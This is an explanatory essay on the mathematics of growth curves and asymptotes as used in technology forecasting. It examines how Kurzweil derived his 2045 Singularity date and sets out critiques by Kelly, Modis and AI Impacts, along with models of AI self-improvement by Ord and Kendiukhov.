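# Exponential growth, asymptotes and threshold dates in technology forecasting

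## What is an asymptote, and which growth curves have one?

Technology forecasting means predicting what technical capabilities people will have, and roughly when. A common method is to take a quantity with a long record, such as the number of transistors on a chip, fit a curve to the record, extend it past the present, and read off a date. The date may be the year computers match the raw processing power of the brain, or the year of "the Singularity", a supposed turning point in history caused by technology.

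The most famous of these dates is the Singularity, which Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and author who did much to popularise the word, puts at 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the name to the point where a mathematical function breaks down, usually because its value approaches infinity. Soft Machines' *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical* gives the example of a function like 1/(t − t₀), which becomes infinite when t reaches t₀, and contrasts it with the exponential growth central to Kurzweil's thinking. His evidence for 2045 is an exponential trend in the rate of progress. An exponential function has a finite value at every date, so 2045 cannot be a singular point of that curve.

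### Four rules of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every equal period, as when a tank gains five litres of water an hour. A quantity that starts at *a* and gains *b* per period is *a* + *bt* after *t* periods.

Exponential growth adds the same percentage in every equal period. In symbols,

$$A(t) = A_0 e^{kt}$$

where $A_0$ is the starting amount and *k* sets the rate. The doubling time, meaning the time the quantity takes to double, is about 0.693/*k*, and it never changes. Something that grows by 7% a year doubles in a little over ten years, whether it is going from one to two or from one million to two million. In everyday speech "exponential" often just means "very fast", which is a different thing. A quantity that gains 1% a century is growing exponentially.

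Under hyperbolic growth the percentage rate itself climbs as the quantity gets bigger. In the simplest case, doubling the quantity doubles its percentage growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes five years, the next takes two and a half, then one and a quarter, and the whole endless series of doublings fits inside ten years. The general formula is

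$$A(t) = \frac{C}{(t^* - t)^p}$$

with *C* and *p* positive. As *t* approaches *t\**, the denominator shrinks to nothing and the value grows past every limit. The date *t\** is one of the constants of the curve. A forecaster who fits a hyperbola to data gets a date along with the fit, without having to pick out any level as important.

These three rules belong to one family, as Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows in a study of what might happen if AI systems helped to build their own successors:

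$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

The left side is the speed at which *A* is growing, and the exponent *r* controls how much that speed depends on *A*'s current size. With *r* = 0, size makes no difference and growth is linear. With *r* = 1, the speed is proportional to the size, which gives exponential growth. Values between 0 and 1 give growth between linear and exponential (*r* = ½ gives growth like *t*²). Any value above 1, even 1.001, gives hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

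In this family, every curve that grows faster than an exponential reaches infinity at a finite date, but this is not true in general. Superexponential growth means any growth whose percentage rate keeps rising, so that doubling times shrink, and hyperbolas are only one kind. Another is 2 raised to the power 2^*t*, which runs 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 as *t* goes from 0 to 4. It eventually outgrows every exponential, yet it is finite at every date. Whether a superexponential curve reaches infinity depends on how steeply its speed rises with its size.

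Logistic growth, the fourth rule, is the one with a brake. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, puts it in words: the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already accomplished and to the growth still to come. His formula is

$$X(t) = \frac{M}{1 + e^{-\alpha(t - t_0)}}$$

where *M* is the final level, *t*₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Biologists use it for rabbits in a fenced field. While there are few rabbits, nearly all the growth lies ahead, so the second factor hardly varies and the population multiplies almost exponentially. Growth is fastest at the midpoint. After that the shortage of grass matters more than the supply of parents, and the numbers level off. Ord writes the same rule as an exponential with a small subtraction, *kA* − *kA*²/*K*, where *K* is the final level. The subtracted term is negligible while *A* is far below *K* and cancels growth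 entirely when *A* gets there. The logistic is the standard example of an S-curve, the name for any growth that starts almost exponentially and then flattens out.

### Two kinds of asymptote

An asymptote is a straight line that a curve approaches to within any distance, however small. On a graph with time along the bottom, the line can be vertical or horizontal, and the two cases mean very different things for a forecast.

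A vertical asymptote stands at a date. The curve passes every finite level before that date arrives. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, and the hyperbola has one at *t\**. A horizontal asymptote lies at a level. When it lies above a growing curve it acts as a ceiling, which the curve approaches and never passes; the logistic has one at *M*. A straight line has neither kind. An exponential has neither kind ahead of it. (Followed backwards it sinks toward zero, so strictly it does have a horizontal asymptote, but as a floor in the remote past, which is no help to anyone dating the future.)

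The phrase "asymptotic growth" is therefore ambiguous. Writers may use it for progress that is about to go vertical or for progress that has nearly stopped. The reader has to work out which is meant unless the sentence says whether the asymptote is vertical or horizontal.

### The curves side by side

The table shows three curves that start at 1. The exponential doubles once per period. The hyperbola has a vertical asymptote at *t* = 10. The logistic, 1,000/(1 + 999 × 2^−*t*), has a ceiling of 1,000 and at first grows at almost the same rate as the exponential.

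| *t* | Exponential: 2^*t* | Hyperbola: 10/(10 − *t*) | Logistic with ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| 9 | 512 | 10 | 339 |
| 9.9 | 955 | 100 | 489 |
| 9.99 | 1,017 | 1,000 | 504 |
| 9.999 | 1,023 | 10,000 | 506 |
| 10 | 1,024 | infinite | 506 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | no usable value | 999 |

For most of the run, the hyperbola looks like the weakest of the three. At *t* = 9 it has reached only 10, while the exponential is at 512. If the periods are years, the hyperbola overtakes the exponential only about three and a half days before the end of the tenth year. It reaches 10,000 with roughly nine hours left, and then grows tenfold each time the remaining time falls to a tenth of what it was.

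The hyperbola's long, slow start comes from the constants, which set all three curves to 1 at *t* = 0 and give the exponential a much faster initial growth rate. Other constants would put the hyperbola ahead from the beginning. With any constants, a hyperbola rises above every exponential before *t\**, and an exponential eventually passes every ceiling.

In the exponential column, the percentage growth stays the same at *t* = 10, where the value is 1,024, and it reaches 2,048 one period later. To get a date from this column, a forecaster has to choose a level first. The value reaches 1,000 just before *t* = 10 and one million just before *t* = 20.

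In the last row, the exponential and the logistic, which differed by about 3% at *t* = 5, differ by a factor of more than a thousand. The hyperbola no longer applies, because its formula gives negative values after *t* = 10 (−1 at *t* = 20), which are meaningless for a quantity of computing power or people. A model with a vertical asymptote can describe the world up to *t\** at most, and describing anything later requires a different model.

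### What a logarithmic axis does

Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal ratios, rather than equal amounts as on an ordinary axis, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Forecasters like these axes because a few decades of progress in computing can span a factor of a million or more, and on an ordinary axis the curve would look flat for all but the last few years.

An exponential becomes a straight line when time is on an ordinary horizontal axis and the quantity is on a logarithmic vertical one, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Modis dismisses the "knee" of the exponential, Kurzweil's term for the moment when the curve seems to turn abruptly upward, because a straight line has no knee. The apparent bend on an ordinary axis depends on the vertical scale. If 2^*t* is drawn for ten periods, it seems to take off at around *t* = 7, where it has an eighth of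 its final height. If it is drawn for twenty, the take-off seems to come at about *t* = 17, and the curve looks flat at *t* = 7.

On a logarithmic axis, a logistic curve starts along nearly the same straight line as an exponential, then bends and levels off beneath its ceiling. But a bend does not prove that a ceiling exists, because linear growth also flattens on a logarithmic axis. A constant gain is a shrinking percentage of a growing total, so the curve flattens even though linear growth has no upper limit.

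The hyperbola bends upward on a logarithmic axis. In the table it takes nine periods to go from 1 to 10, nine tenths of a period to go from 10 to 100, and nine hundredths to go from 100 to 1,000. Those three steps have equal height on the logarithmic axis, so the curve keeps getting steeper and still goes vertical at *t* = 10. The logarithm of something that grows without limit also grows without limit, so the change of axis cannot remove the asymptote. An upward bend indicates superexponential growth but not necessarily an asymptote, since the curve 2, 4, 16, 256 also bends upward without ever becoming infinite. A hyperbola becomes a straight line if both axes are logarithmic and the horizontal one measures the time left until *t\**, but drawing that graph requires knowing *t\** already.

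### Three senses of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function becomes infinite or otherwise has no proper value. Ord uses the word in this sense, to mean only that a model has a vertical asymptote at some date. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Modellers generally expect the curve to stop matching reality somewhere before *t\**, much as physicists often take a singularity in their equations to show where a theory stops working.

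The use of "singularity" for an upheaval in human history goes back at least to an obituary of John von Neumann, the mathematician and computing pioneer, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as we know them. Ulam's sentence contains no measured quantity and no date. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term for a point near which a function behaves more wildly than any hyperbola does, but Ulam gives no sign that either man meant it technically. Modis stresses that Ulam wrote that progress "gives the appearance" of approaching such a point, and takes this as a strong hint of illusion. One sentence of a friend's paraphrase is weak evidence for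 that reading.

The British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore build a still better one, leading to an upheaval he called an "intelligence explosion". His argument doesn't specify how long each round of improvement would take or how large the gain would be, so we can't tell from it whether the resulting curve would be exponential, hyperbolic or logistic. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good also hints that people could not predict how the later machines would work, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

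The idea of a horizon past which prediction fails is central to Vinge (1993), *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, reports that writers who tried to extrapolate carefully had run into "an opaque wall across the future". He calls the Singularity "a point where our models must be discarded". He also expected a specific upheaval, the creation of intelligence greater than human, whereas he thought von Neumann had still had ordinary progress in mind. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* credits Vinge with adopting a mathematical term for a growth rate that goes to infinity. The word may well have come from there, but his 1993 definition is based on the failure of models and does not require anything to become infinite. He did not calculate a *t\**. He relied largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware,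 and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) also says that the metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole, "not to a point of infinity". The event horizon is the boundary past which an outside observer can hardly see, and he notes that densities there are large but finite. This answers the simplest objection, that he mistook an exponential for a hyperbola, but it doesn't explain the date. The analogy fails because the equations of physics determine where a black hole's horizon lies, while an exponential curve's equation gives no such point.

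## How is a date read off an exponential curve, and what does Kurzweil's 2045 mark?

The threshold is the level a forecaster picks on an exponential curve, and the threshold date is when the curve should cross that level. Calculating the date takes three numbers and one line of algebra.

### The crossing formula

Suppose a quantity stands at $A_0$ today and doubles every $D$ years. After $t$ years it has doubled $t/D$ times:

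$$A(t) = A_0 \times 2^{t/D}$$

Setting $A(t)$ equal to a threshold $L$ and solving for $t$ gives

$$\text{crossing date} = \text{today} + D \times \log_2\left(\frac{L}{A_0}\right)$$

The logarithm to base 2 counts doublings. It is 1 for a twofold increase, 2 for a fourfold increase, and just under 10 for a thousandfold increase. A millionfold increase takes just under 20 doublings and a billionfold increase just under 30. The wait until a threshold is reached equals the number of doublings remaining multiplied by the doubling time.

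In a hypothetical case, a thousand dollars buys a machine that does 10¹² calculations a second, and that figure doubles every two years. A forecaster believes something important will happen when it reaches 10¹⁵. That threshold is a thousand times the present level, so reaching it takes about ten doublings, or twenty years.

If the forecaster decides that the important level is 10¹⁶ instead of 10¹⁵, the date moves 3.3 doubling times later, which here is 6.6 years. Every tenfold rise adds the same delay, even one from 10³⁰ to 10³¹, because it always takes 3.3 doublings. Misjudging the present level shifts the date in the same way. If today's machine does only half of what the forecaster thinks, the crossing comes one doubling time late.

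An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait by the same proportion, so forecasts of more distant thresholds are off by more years. If the true doubling time is two and a half years instead of two, a thousandfold increase takes twenty-five years instead of twenty, and a billionfold increase takes seventy-five instead of sixty.

Vagueness about the threshold's level therefore tends to cause more error in the date than a wrong doubling time does when the threshold is near, and less when it is remote. A 10% error in the doubling time moves the date as far as a tenfold error in the threshold only when the threshold is about 33 doublings away, which is growth by a factor of ten billion.

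Exponential growth is some help to a forecaster who has to guess at a level, because a large error in the level can shift the date by only a few years. Kurzweil reports four ways of estimating how much computation it would take to reproduce what a human brain does, and the results range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second. That hundredfold range is about 6.6 doublings. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, it reaches the two ends of the range less than seven years apart.

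Because the date depends on the logarithm of the threshold, changing the threshold by a factor of ten may hardly move the date. This tolerance can make a forecast seem robust even when its threshold is arbitrary. A stable date is evidence of when the curve will pass through a certain region, but not that anything will happen there.

### From a thousand dollars to 2045

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, derived his date from the price of computing. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the derivation step by step in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). The page numbers below come from that reconstruction and do not match the first hardcover edition, whose contents list places "Setting a Date for the Singularity" after page 127.

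Kurzweil projects that a thousand dollars will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second by the early 2030s (p. 119). In 2005 the world was spending more than 10¹¹ dollars a year on computation, and he expected this to rise to a trillion dollars (10¹²) by 2030 (pp. 119–20). A trillion dollars is a billion times a thousand dollars, so one year's purchases would add 10²⁶ calculations per second.

He also puts the capacity of all living human brains at about 10²⁶ calculations per second (p. 113), or 10¹⁶ for each of ten billion people, which rounds the population up generously. So in the early 2030s, humanity would be manufacturing as much raw computing capacity every year as all its brains contain. By the mid-2040s, a thousand dollars would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and a year's output would be a billion times the capacity of all human brains combined (p. 120).

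| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Yearly spending on computation | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| New capacity each year, in calculations per second | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Multiple of all human brains | 1 | 1,000,000,000 |

Kurzweil places the turning point in the mid-2040s rather than the early 2030s, the first column, where machines draw level. He argues that the expansion of intelligence will not be profound enough until the later date (p. 120). In the questions and answers that accompany *The Singularity Is Near*, he writes that he sets the date as 2045 because it represents "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability", and gives the billionfold figure immediately afterwards.

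AI Impacts objects that there is no particular reason to choose a billion. If the Singularity is a particular event, it is unclear why it should happen only at that multiple, or why a world that adds computing equal to all of humanity's each year would not already be in upheaval. The group allows that a billion might make sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should have happened. That would be reasonable, but it would change the forecast from "the Singularity will come in 2045" to "the Singularity will come no later than 2045".

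One of the smaller gaps the group lists is that Kurzweil counts the hardware produced in a year, although his conclusion concerns all the hardware in existence. This matters little, because if output doubles every year, all earlier years' production adds up to no more than the latest year's. Counting everything therefore at most doubles the total, which by the crossing formula brings the date forward by at most one year.

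Software is a more serious gap. Kurzweil calls hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient" (p. 126 in AI Impacts' numbering). He expected the software to come from studying the brain, and argued that it would arrive in time because brain scanning was improving exponentially, with resolution doubling each year. Calculating a crossing date requires a threshold as well as a doubling time, but he doesn't say what scanning resolution would be enough for a complete understanding of intelligence. AI Impacts notes that he never compares the pace of software with the pace of hardware in years. The calculation behind 2045 therefore covers only hardware. His prediction of human-level software in the 2020s is a separate judgement, on which he also made a bet.

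### Moving the threshold

The dates in the next table are calculated from Kurzweil's figures, but he does not give them himself. The calculation assumes that annual output matches all human brains in 2032 and that spending stays at a trillion dollars a year, so output grows only as fast as computing gets cheaper. The first column of dates uses a doubling time of 5.2 months, which is the rate needed for a billionfold increase by 2045. The other two use doubling times that Kurzweil has published, about a year (in 2005) and about sixteen months (in 2024).

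| Yearly output as a multiple of all human brains | Doublings after 2032 | Doubling every 5.2 months | Doubling every year | Doubling every 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 10 | 2036 | 2042 | 2045 |
| One million | 20 | 2041 | 2052 | 2059 |
| One billion | 30 | 2045 | 2062 | 2072 |
| One trillion | 40 | 2049 | 2072 | 2085 |

From the 5.2-month column, a forecaster could have justified 2036, 2041 or 2049 with the same curve and the same amount of evidence. If Kurzweil had chosen a thousand times the brainpower of the whole species, which is already a high threshold, his date would have been 2036 instead of 2045, and if he had chosen a trillion times, it would have been 2049.

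Across the row for a billion, the doubling time makes a far larger difference. Kurzweil says in the questions and answers that yearly doubling produces a factor of a thousand in ten years, a million in twenty and a billion in thirty. Thirty years from the early 2030s is the early 2060s, but his two columns of figures are only about thirteen years apart.

Part of the mismatch probably comes from a cautious starting figure. In the same questions and answers, Kurzweil expects a thousand dollars to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2020, and about a thousand brains' worth, or 10¹⁹, by 2030. Compared with those figures, 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s looks deliberately low. AI Impacts gives his projection for annual output in that period as 10²⁶ to 10²⁹, so at the top end humanity would already be producing a thousand times its own brainpower each year. If the calculation starts from 10¹⁹ in 2030 instead,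 yearly doublings reach the billionfold level in about 2053, which is closer to 2045 but still too late. Reaching it by 2045 would take a doubling about every eight months.

Kurzweil has another resource, which is that he does not think the doubling time stays constant. In the 2005 book he describes "a second level of exponential growth", in which money flows into a technology as it becomes more useful and the rate of growth itself grows exponentially. The simple crossing formula then fails and needs replacing. If the pace starts at $r$ doublings a year and itself doubles every $T$ years, the number of doublings after $t$ years is

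$$N(t) = \frac{rT}{0.693}\left(2^{t/T} - 1\right)$$

and the crossing comes when $N$ reaches the number of doublings required. To get 30 doublings between 2032 and 2045, starting from one a year, the pace would have to double about every six years. By 2045 computing would be doubling in price-performance every two or three months. Growth of this kind is superexponential, but it remains finite at every date, so even here the forecaster has to supply the threshold.

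This is mathematically possible, but Kurzweil's later figures show no sign of it. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005. His chart runs to 2023, so that gain represents 13.5 doublings in eighteen years, or one every sixteen months, which agrees with the doubling time he gives elsewhere in the book. The trend has been steady, but doubling "about every year" would have produced a gain of about 262,000 times over the same period, more than twenty times as large.

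This is compatible with his expectation for the early 2030s, since 10¹⁷ calculations per second for a thousand dollars left a wide margin. But it affects his 2005 argument about the years after that, which depended on computing speeding up sharply. If computing doubled every sixteen months, it would increase about a thousandfold in the thirteen years from 2032 to 2045. Kurzweil nevertheless concludes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity".

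He could say so partly because the event predicted for 2045 had changed. The 2024 book keeps the date but describes people merging with AI and extending their minds "many millions-fold". It no longer mentions a factor of a billion or compares a year's manufactured hardware with all human brains. The increase is now in a person's mental capacity, relative to what biology provided. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes another version, in which humanity multiplies its effective intelligence a billionfold by 2045 through the same merger.

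A drop from a billion to a million in the same quantity should bring the date forward by ten doublings, which would take four years at the pace the original calculation needed, or thirteen at sixteen months each. We can't apply that correction directly, because the quantities differ and "many millions" is imprecise. But Kurzweil kept the date at 2045 when both the number and the thing measured changed, so it is better read as his standing estimate of when the changes he describes will be enormous than as the output of any one calculation.

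### Why every date looks like the brink

Kurzweil also describes the approach to 2045 by the shape of the curve. In the 2005 book, he wrote that technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", a point labelled on his graph of exponential growth. The Singularity is the "nearly vertical" stretch further up, though he adds that growth rates there remain finite. In the 2024 book, he writes that the world entered "the sharply steepening part" of the curve in the early 2020s.

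But the knee, as Modis pointed out, moves with the vertical scale, and a line of algebra shows why. Moving *s* years along an exponential gives

$$A(t+s) = A_0 \times 2^{(t+s)/D} = 2^{s/D} \times A(t)$$

On an exponential curve, a later stretch equals an earlier stretch of the same length multiplied by a constant. Scaling the vertical axis to fit removes that constant, so two graphs that cover the same number of years, one ending in 1950 and the other in 2045, look identical except for their labels. In both, the curve seems to take off about three doubling times before the right-hand edge, so the take-off will always seem to have just begun on a graph that ends at the present.

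In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium in 2006, the technology writer Kevin Kelly centrally argued that an observer anywhere on an exponential curve looks back and sees a long flat past and a steep present. Kelly calls the wall ahead a phantom that moves with the observer. He reposted the essay twenty years later with a preface saying that the perception persists and is still an illusion.

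An update to the essay describes graphs by Philip Winston that make the point without algebra. The first shows progress appearing to go vertical thirty years from now. Winston then extends the same curve by ten years and rescales the axis to fit. The part that had looked vertical is now almost flat, and the curve looks vertical at the new edge instead. Each time he repeats this, the previous singularity flattens in the same way. If progress doubles every year, ten more years multiply the height of the curve by 1,024, so a peak that filled a graph ten centimetres tall shrinks to a tenth of a millimetre, about the width of a fine pen line.

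Kelly overstates this once, when he writes that an exponential shows an "infinite slope" at any arbitrary end point. The slope there is finite, though it looks steep compared with the slopes before it. This correction doesn't undermine his argument and may strengthen it, since his complaint is that people mistake a steep line for a vertical one.

The phrase "nearly vertical" can be checked against Kurzweil's own figures. In 2005 he estimated that the rate of paradigm shift, meaning the rate at which people replace one basic technical approach with another, was doubling every decade. If that continued, the rate in 2045 would be about 23 times the rate in 2000, so a single year would bring as much change as 23 years did at the turn of the century. That would be hard to live through. But the rate would be 11 times the 2000 rate in 2035 and 45 times in 2055, and nothing in this sequence makes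 2045 the point where the curve turns nearly vertical. Kurzweil does say "right now" when he gives the ten-year doubling, and he expects machines that design machines to speed it up. Even so, a curve of technical progress cannot show whether people could keep up with 23 times the pace, because that depends on the people.

### What equal doublings do

Kurzweil answered Kelly within months, in the reply where he likens the Singularity to an event horizon. He conceded most of the mathematics, agreeing that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same everywhere, and that the Singularity "is not a discrete event". But he disputed that a curve with no special point implies a world without major events.

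Kurzweil's example is the internet. Only a few thousand scientists cared when the Arpanet, the research network from which the internet grew, went from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 in a year, and then to 40,000 and 80,000. Ten years later, he says, the network went from 10 million nodes to 20 million, 40 million and 80 million. These later doublings changed how ordinary people lived, although the two stretches look identical on a logarithmic graph.

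This is a good argument, and Kelly's essay doesn't answer it. An exponential curve has no special level of its own, but its surroundings may provide one. A river that rises by the same percentage every hour has no knee in its graph, but at some hour it overflows its embankment, whose height can be measured before the flood. Similarly, the world's population gives a scale for the internet. A network with 10,000 nodes leaves out nearly everyone, and one with tens of millions begins to include them.

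Modis saw that the "knee" could be given a meaning this way, as the moment when growth that is still exponential begins to have a very serious impact on society. He called this a subjective definition with large uncertainties. (His further claim, that such growth is by then approaching a ceiling, depends on S-curves.) The uncertainty varies a good deal from case to case, because deciding what counts as a "very serious impact" takes much more judgment than identifying the height of an embankment.

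Applied to Kurzweil's own calculation, the internet example supports the early 2030s more than 2045. Equality with the human brain has an outside standard, the brain itself, even if people dispute whether 10¹⁶ calculations per second is the right estimate or whether raw calculation is the right thing to compare. There is no such standard for a billion times all human brains. To justify that threshold in the way the internet example suggests, Kurzweil would need to name something in the world that is unaffected at a hundred million times and gives way at a billion.

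Kelly also treats the two events as one. He describes the Singularity as the point where computer intelligence overtakes human intelligence, and gives Kurzweil's date for it as about 2040. In the 2005 calculation, the Singularity comes more than a decade after that point. The mistake is easy to make, since readers would expect the date to mark the overtaking.

Kelly's other argument, which would apply even to a well-chosen threshold, is that people inside a great transition cannot perceive it. He thinks the first speakers did not notice that they had invented language, and that the next century will feel ordinary to those living in it, with the change visible only afterwards. He may be right, and Kurzweil partly concedes the point by agreeing that the Singularity is not a discrete event. But engineers can still record the year in which a thousand dollars buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second,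 whether or not that year feels special. Kelly's argument is a reason to doubt only that there will be a rupture everyone recognises on the day.

### The countdown chart

The exchange also concerned a graph, and Kelly got its mathematics wrong. The graph, called "Countdown to Singularity", is on page 17 of the 2005 book and plots landmark events in the history of life and technology, from the first cells to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line.

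Kelly reads the line as exponential growth. He writes that the exponential is built into the axes of a log-log graph, so the take-off becomes perfectly straight. An exponential is straight when only the vertical axis is logarithmic, but on a log-log graph it bends upward. For example, the times 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 are evenly spaced along a logarithmic axis, but the curve 2^*t* has doubled *t* times by time *t*, so each step up is twice the last. A power law, such as *t*² or 1/*t*, is straight on a log-log graph.

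He also claims, incorrectly, that any log-log graph of a function shows a singularity at time zero. The function *t*² is a straight line on such a graph, and its value at time zero is zero. A logarithmic axis cannot show zero, which lies infinitely far along it, so if the axis measures years before the present, the present does not appear on the graph.

The straight line on Kurzweil's countdown chart means that the gap between one event and the next is a roughly constant fraction of the time that remained until 2005, when the book was published. According to his caption, cells came two billion years after the origin of life, and the World Wide Web came fourteen years after the personal computer. Life began something like four billion years ago and the personal computer appeared about thirty years before the book, so the fraction is roughly half in both cases. If every event followed that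 rule, the next landmark after the Web would come about halfway between 1990 and 2005, the one after that halfway through the remaining time, and so on, with infinitely many landmarks before the book's publication.

That is a hyperbola. If each gap is a fixed fraction *c* of the remaining time τ, events arrive at a rate of about 1/(*c*τ) a year, which becomes infinite when τ reaches zero. Kevin Drum, a blogger for the *Washington Monthly*, extended the line on Kurzweil's chart towards the present, and Kelly was surprised to find that it put the singularity at "now". The line ends there because whoever draws such a chart puts zero at the present. *Machines of Loving Grace* makes the same objection in the caption to its copy of the chart, calling it a linear countdown to the present on a logarithmic scale rather than an exponential trend.

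Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He replied that a trend can be extended only when time is on a linear axis and the growing or shrinking quantity is on a logarithmic one, and that even then the forecaster must check that something can sustain the growth. He is right about this chart, because its horizontal axis stops before the present and so no extension of the line could reach 2045. He says the graph was only meant to show that the pace of change has quickened.

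Whether the chart shows even that depends on how people choose landmarks. Kelly imagines Benjamin Franklin (who actually died in 1790) drawing the same chart in 1800 and finding the singularity due then. If Franklin used a modern list without the entries later than his own day, his line would not stay straight, because the last gap he could plot, from printing to the industrial revolution, lasted about three centuries and ended close to his own time. To straighten the line, he would have to add inventions from his own era that a modern list leaves out. He very likely would have added them, since developments in one's own lifetime seem important.

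Kurzweil's defence is that fifteen separate lists of key events, from sources as different as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, all give much the same line. This answers the charge that he picked the events to suit himself, but it is a weaker answer to the charge that the lists favour recent events, because compilers from about the same period share the same recent past. A firmer test would be to count events by a rule that does not depend on when the person counting was born, and to plot the dates on a linear axis. If the gaps between events then shrank by the same percentage in every decade, the pace would be exponential and would stay finite at every date. If the gaps kept shrinking in proportion to the time left before some fixed year, that year would come from the data.

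## What must a process do to reach infinity at a finite date?

A curve supplies its own date only if its percentage growth rate rises, and rises fast enough. How fast is enough follows from the equation behind linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

When *r* = 1 the solution is the exponential $A_0 e^{kt}$, which is finite at every date.

When *r* is above 1, dividing by $A^r$ and integrating from the starting value gives

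$$\frac{1}{A^{r-1}} = \frac{1}{A_0^{r-1}} - (r-1)kt$$

The right-hand side falls by the same amount in every period, so it reaches zero at a definite time. The left-hand side is zero only if *A* is infinite. If $g_0 = kA_0^{r-1}$ is the percentage growth rate at the start, that time is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{(r-1)\,g_0}$$

A quantity that starts growing at 10% a year reaches infinity in ten years if *r* = 2, in a hundred years if *r* = 1.1, and in a thousand years if *r* = 1.01. When *r* = 2, the quantity follows the hyperbola 10/(10 − *t*).

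Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, uses both cases in turn. He measures AI by processor performance, which he takes to double every eighteen months, and assumes for illustration that human engineers score a hundred times higher on the same scale. While humans design the machines, growth is exponential and AI reaches the human level in about ten years. After that the machines design themselves, *r* becomes 2, and performance reaches infinity in another 2.2 years. Counting from 2019, he puts the singularity around 2030, which he regards as a lower bound. If *r* became 1.1 instead, with the same growth rate at the moment of the switch, the second phase would take nearly 22 years.

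### The blow-up condition

Growth need not follow a power of *A* at all. Suppose the speed is some other function of size, *f*(*A*). Climbing a small step *dA* then takes a time *dA*/*f*(*A*), and adding up all the steps from the present level to infinity gives the date:

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

If this total is finite, the curve has a vertical asymptote. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. He adds that *f* must be positive at every level on the way up, since growth stops wherever the speed falls to zero.

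In terms of doublings, the condition is that the doubling times add up to a finite total. An exponential's doubling times are all equal, so their sum is infinite. When *r* = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the sum is finite. If doubling times shrink too slowly, their sum is still infinite. For example, if successive doublings take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on, the total grows without limit, because the third and fourth add up to more than half a year, as do the next four, the next eight, and so on. If they take 1, ¼, 1/9, 1/16 of a year and so on, the total is less than twenty months.

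The function *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A* produces roughly the slower of those two series, and *A*(log *A*)² produces roughly the faster one. The boundary between growth that reaches infinity at a finite date and growth that does not lies somewhere between them. Ord lists functions closer to the boundary, such as *A* log *A* log(log *A*), that do not produce a singularity but would if their last factor were raised to any power above 1. Kendiukhov derives the same integral and notes that no single function marks the boundary.

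### What Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil disagreed about

The roboticist Hans Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil discussed this border in letters between 1999 and 2003. One equation in the exchange was

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^{(n+1)/n} \quad\text{with solution}\quad x = \left(\frac{n}{n-t}\right)^n$$

which starts at *x* = 1 and becomes infinite at *t* = *n*. The exponent is 2 when *n* = 1 and 1.1 when *n* = 10. As *n* grows the exponent sinks toward 1, the singularity recedes, and the curve turns into the ordinary exponential *e^t*. So a modeller can put the singularity at any distance by a small change in an exponent that nobody has measured well.

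Another was *dx*/*dt* = *x*(1 + log *x*). Here the logarithm of *x* itself grows exponentially, which makes *x* a double exponential,

$$x = e^{\,e^t - 1}$$

and this is finite at every date. Kurzweil preferred it. According to Ord, he found it hard to explain how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world", and he thought that double exponential growth was already visible in the long-run record. He also had a mechanism, which Ord later arrived at independently: if each researcher's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers, because people learn a little from one another, the total is proportional to *A* log *A*.

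The mechanism is reasonable, but the argument from a finite world is weaker than it looks, because a double exponential also outgrows any finite world. Take the singular curve with *n* = 10 and a double exponential that starts at the same level with the same growth rate. At *t* = 5 the singular curve has reached 1,024 and the double exponential about 10⁶⁴. Shortly afterwards the double exponential exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. The singular curve overtakes it only about 10⁻⁹⁵⁵ of a time unit before *t* = 10, when the singular curve becomes infinite. Kurzweil's equation therefore removes the vertical asymptote without making the growth any gentler. His own later figures for the price of computing show a steady exponential rather than a double one.

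### Thresholds near a vertical asymptote

When *A* reaches a level *L* on a singular curve, the time left until *t\** is $(A_0/L)^{r-1}$ times the total time from the start to *t\**. The table gives the dates at which three curves reach four levels. Both singular curves start at 1 and initially grow by 10% per period.

| Level | Exponential: 2^*t* | *r* = 2, infinite at *t* = 10 | *r* = 1.1, infinite at *t* = 100 |
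|---|---|---|---|
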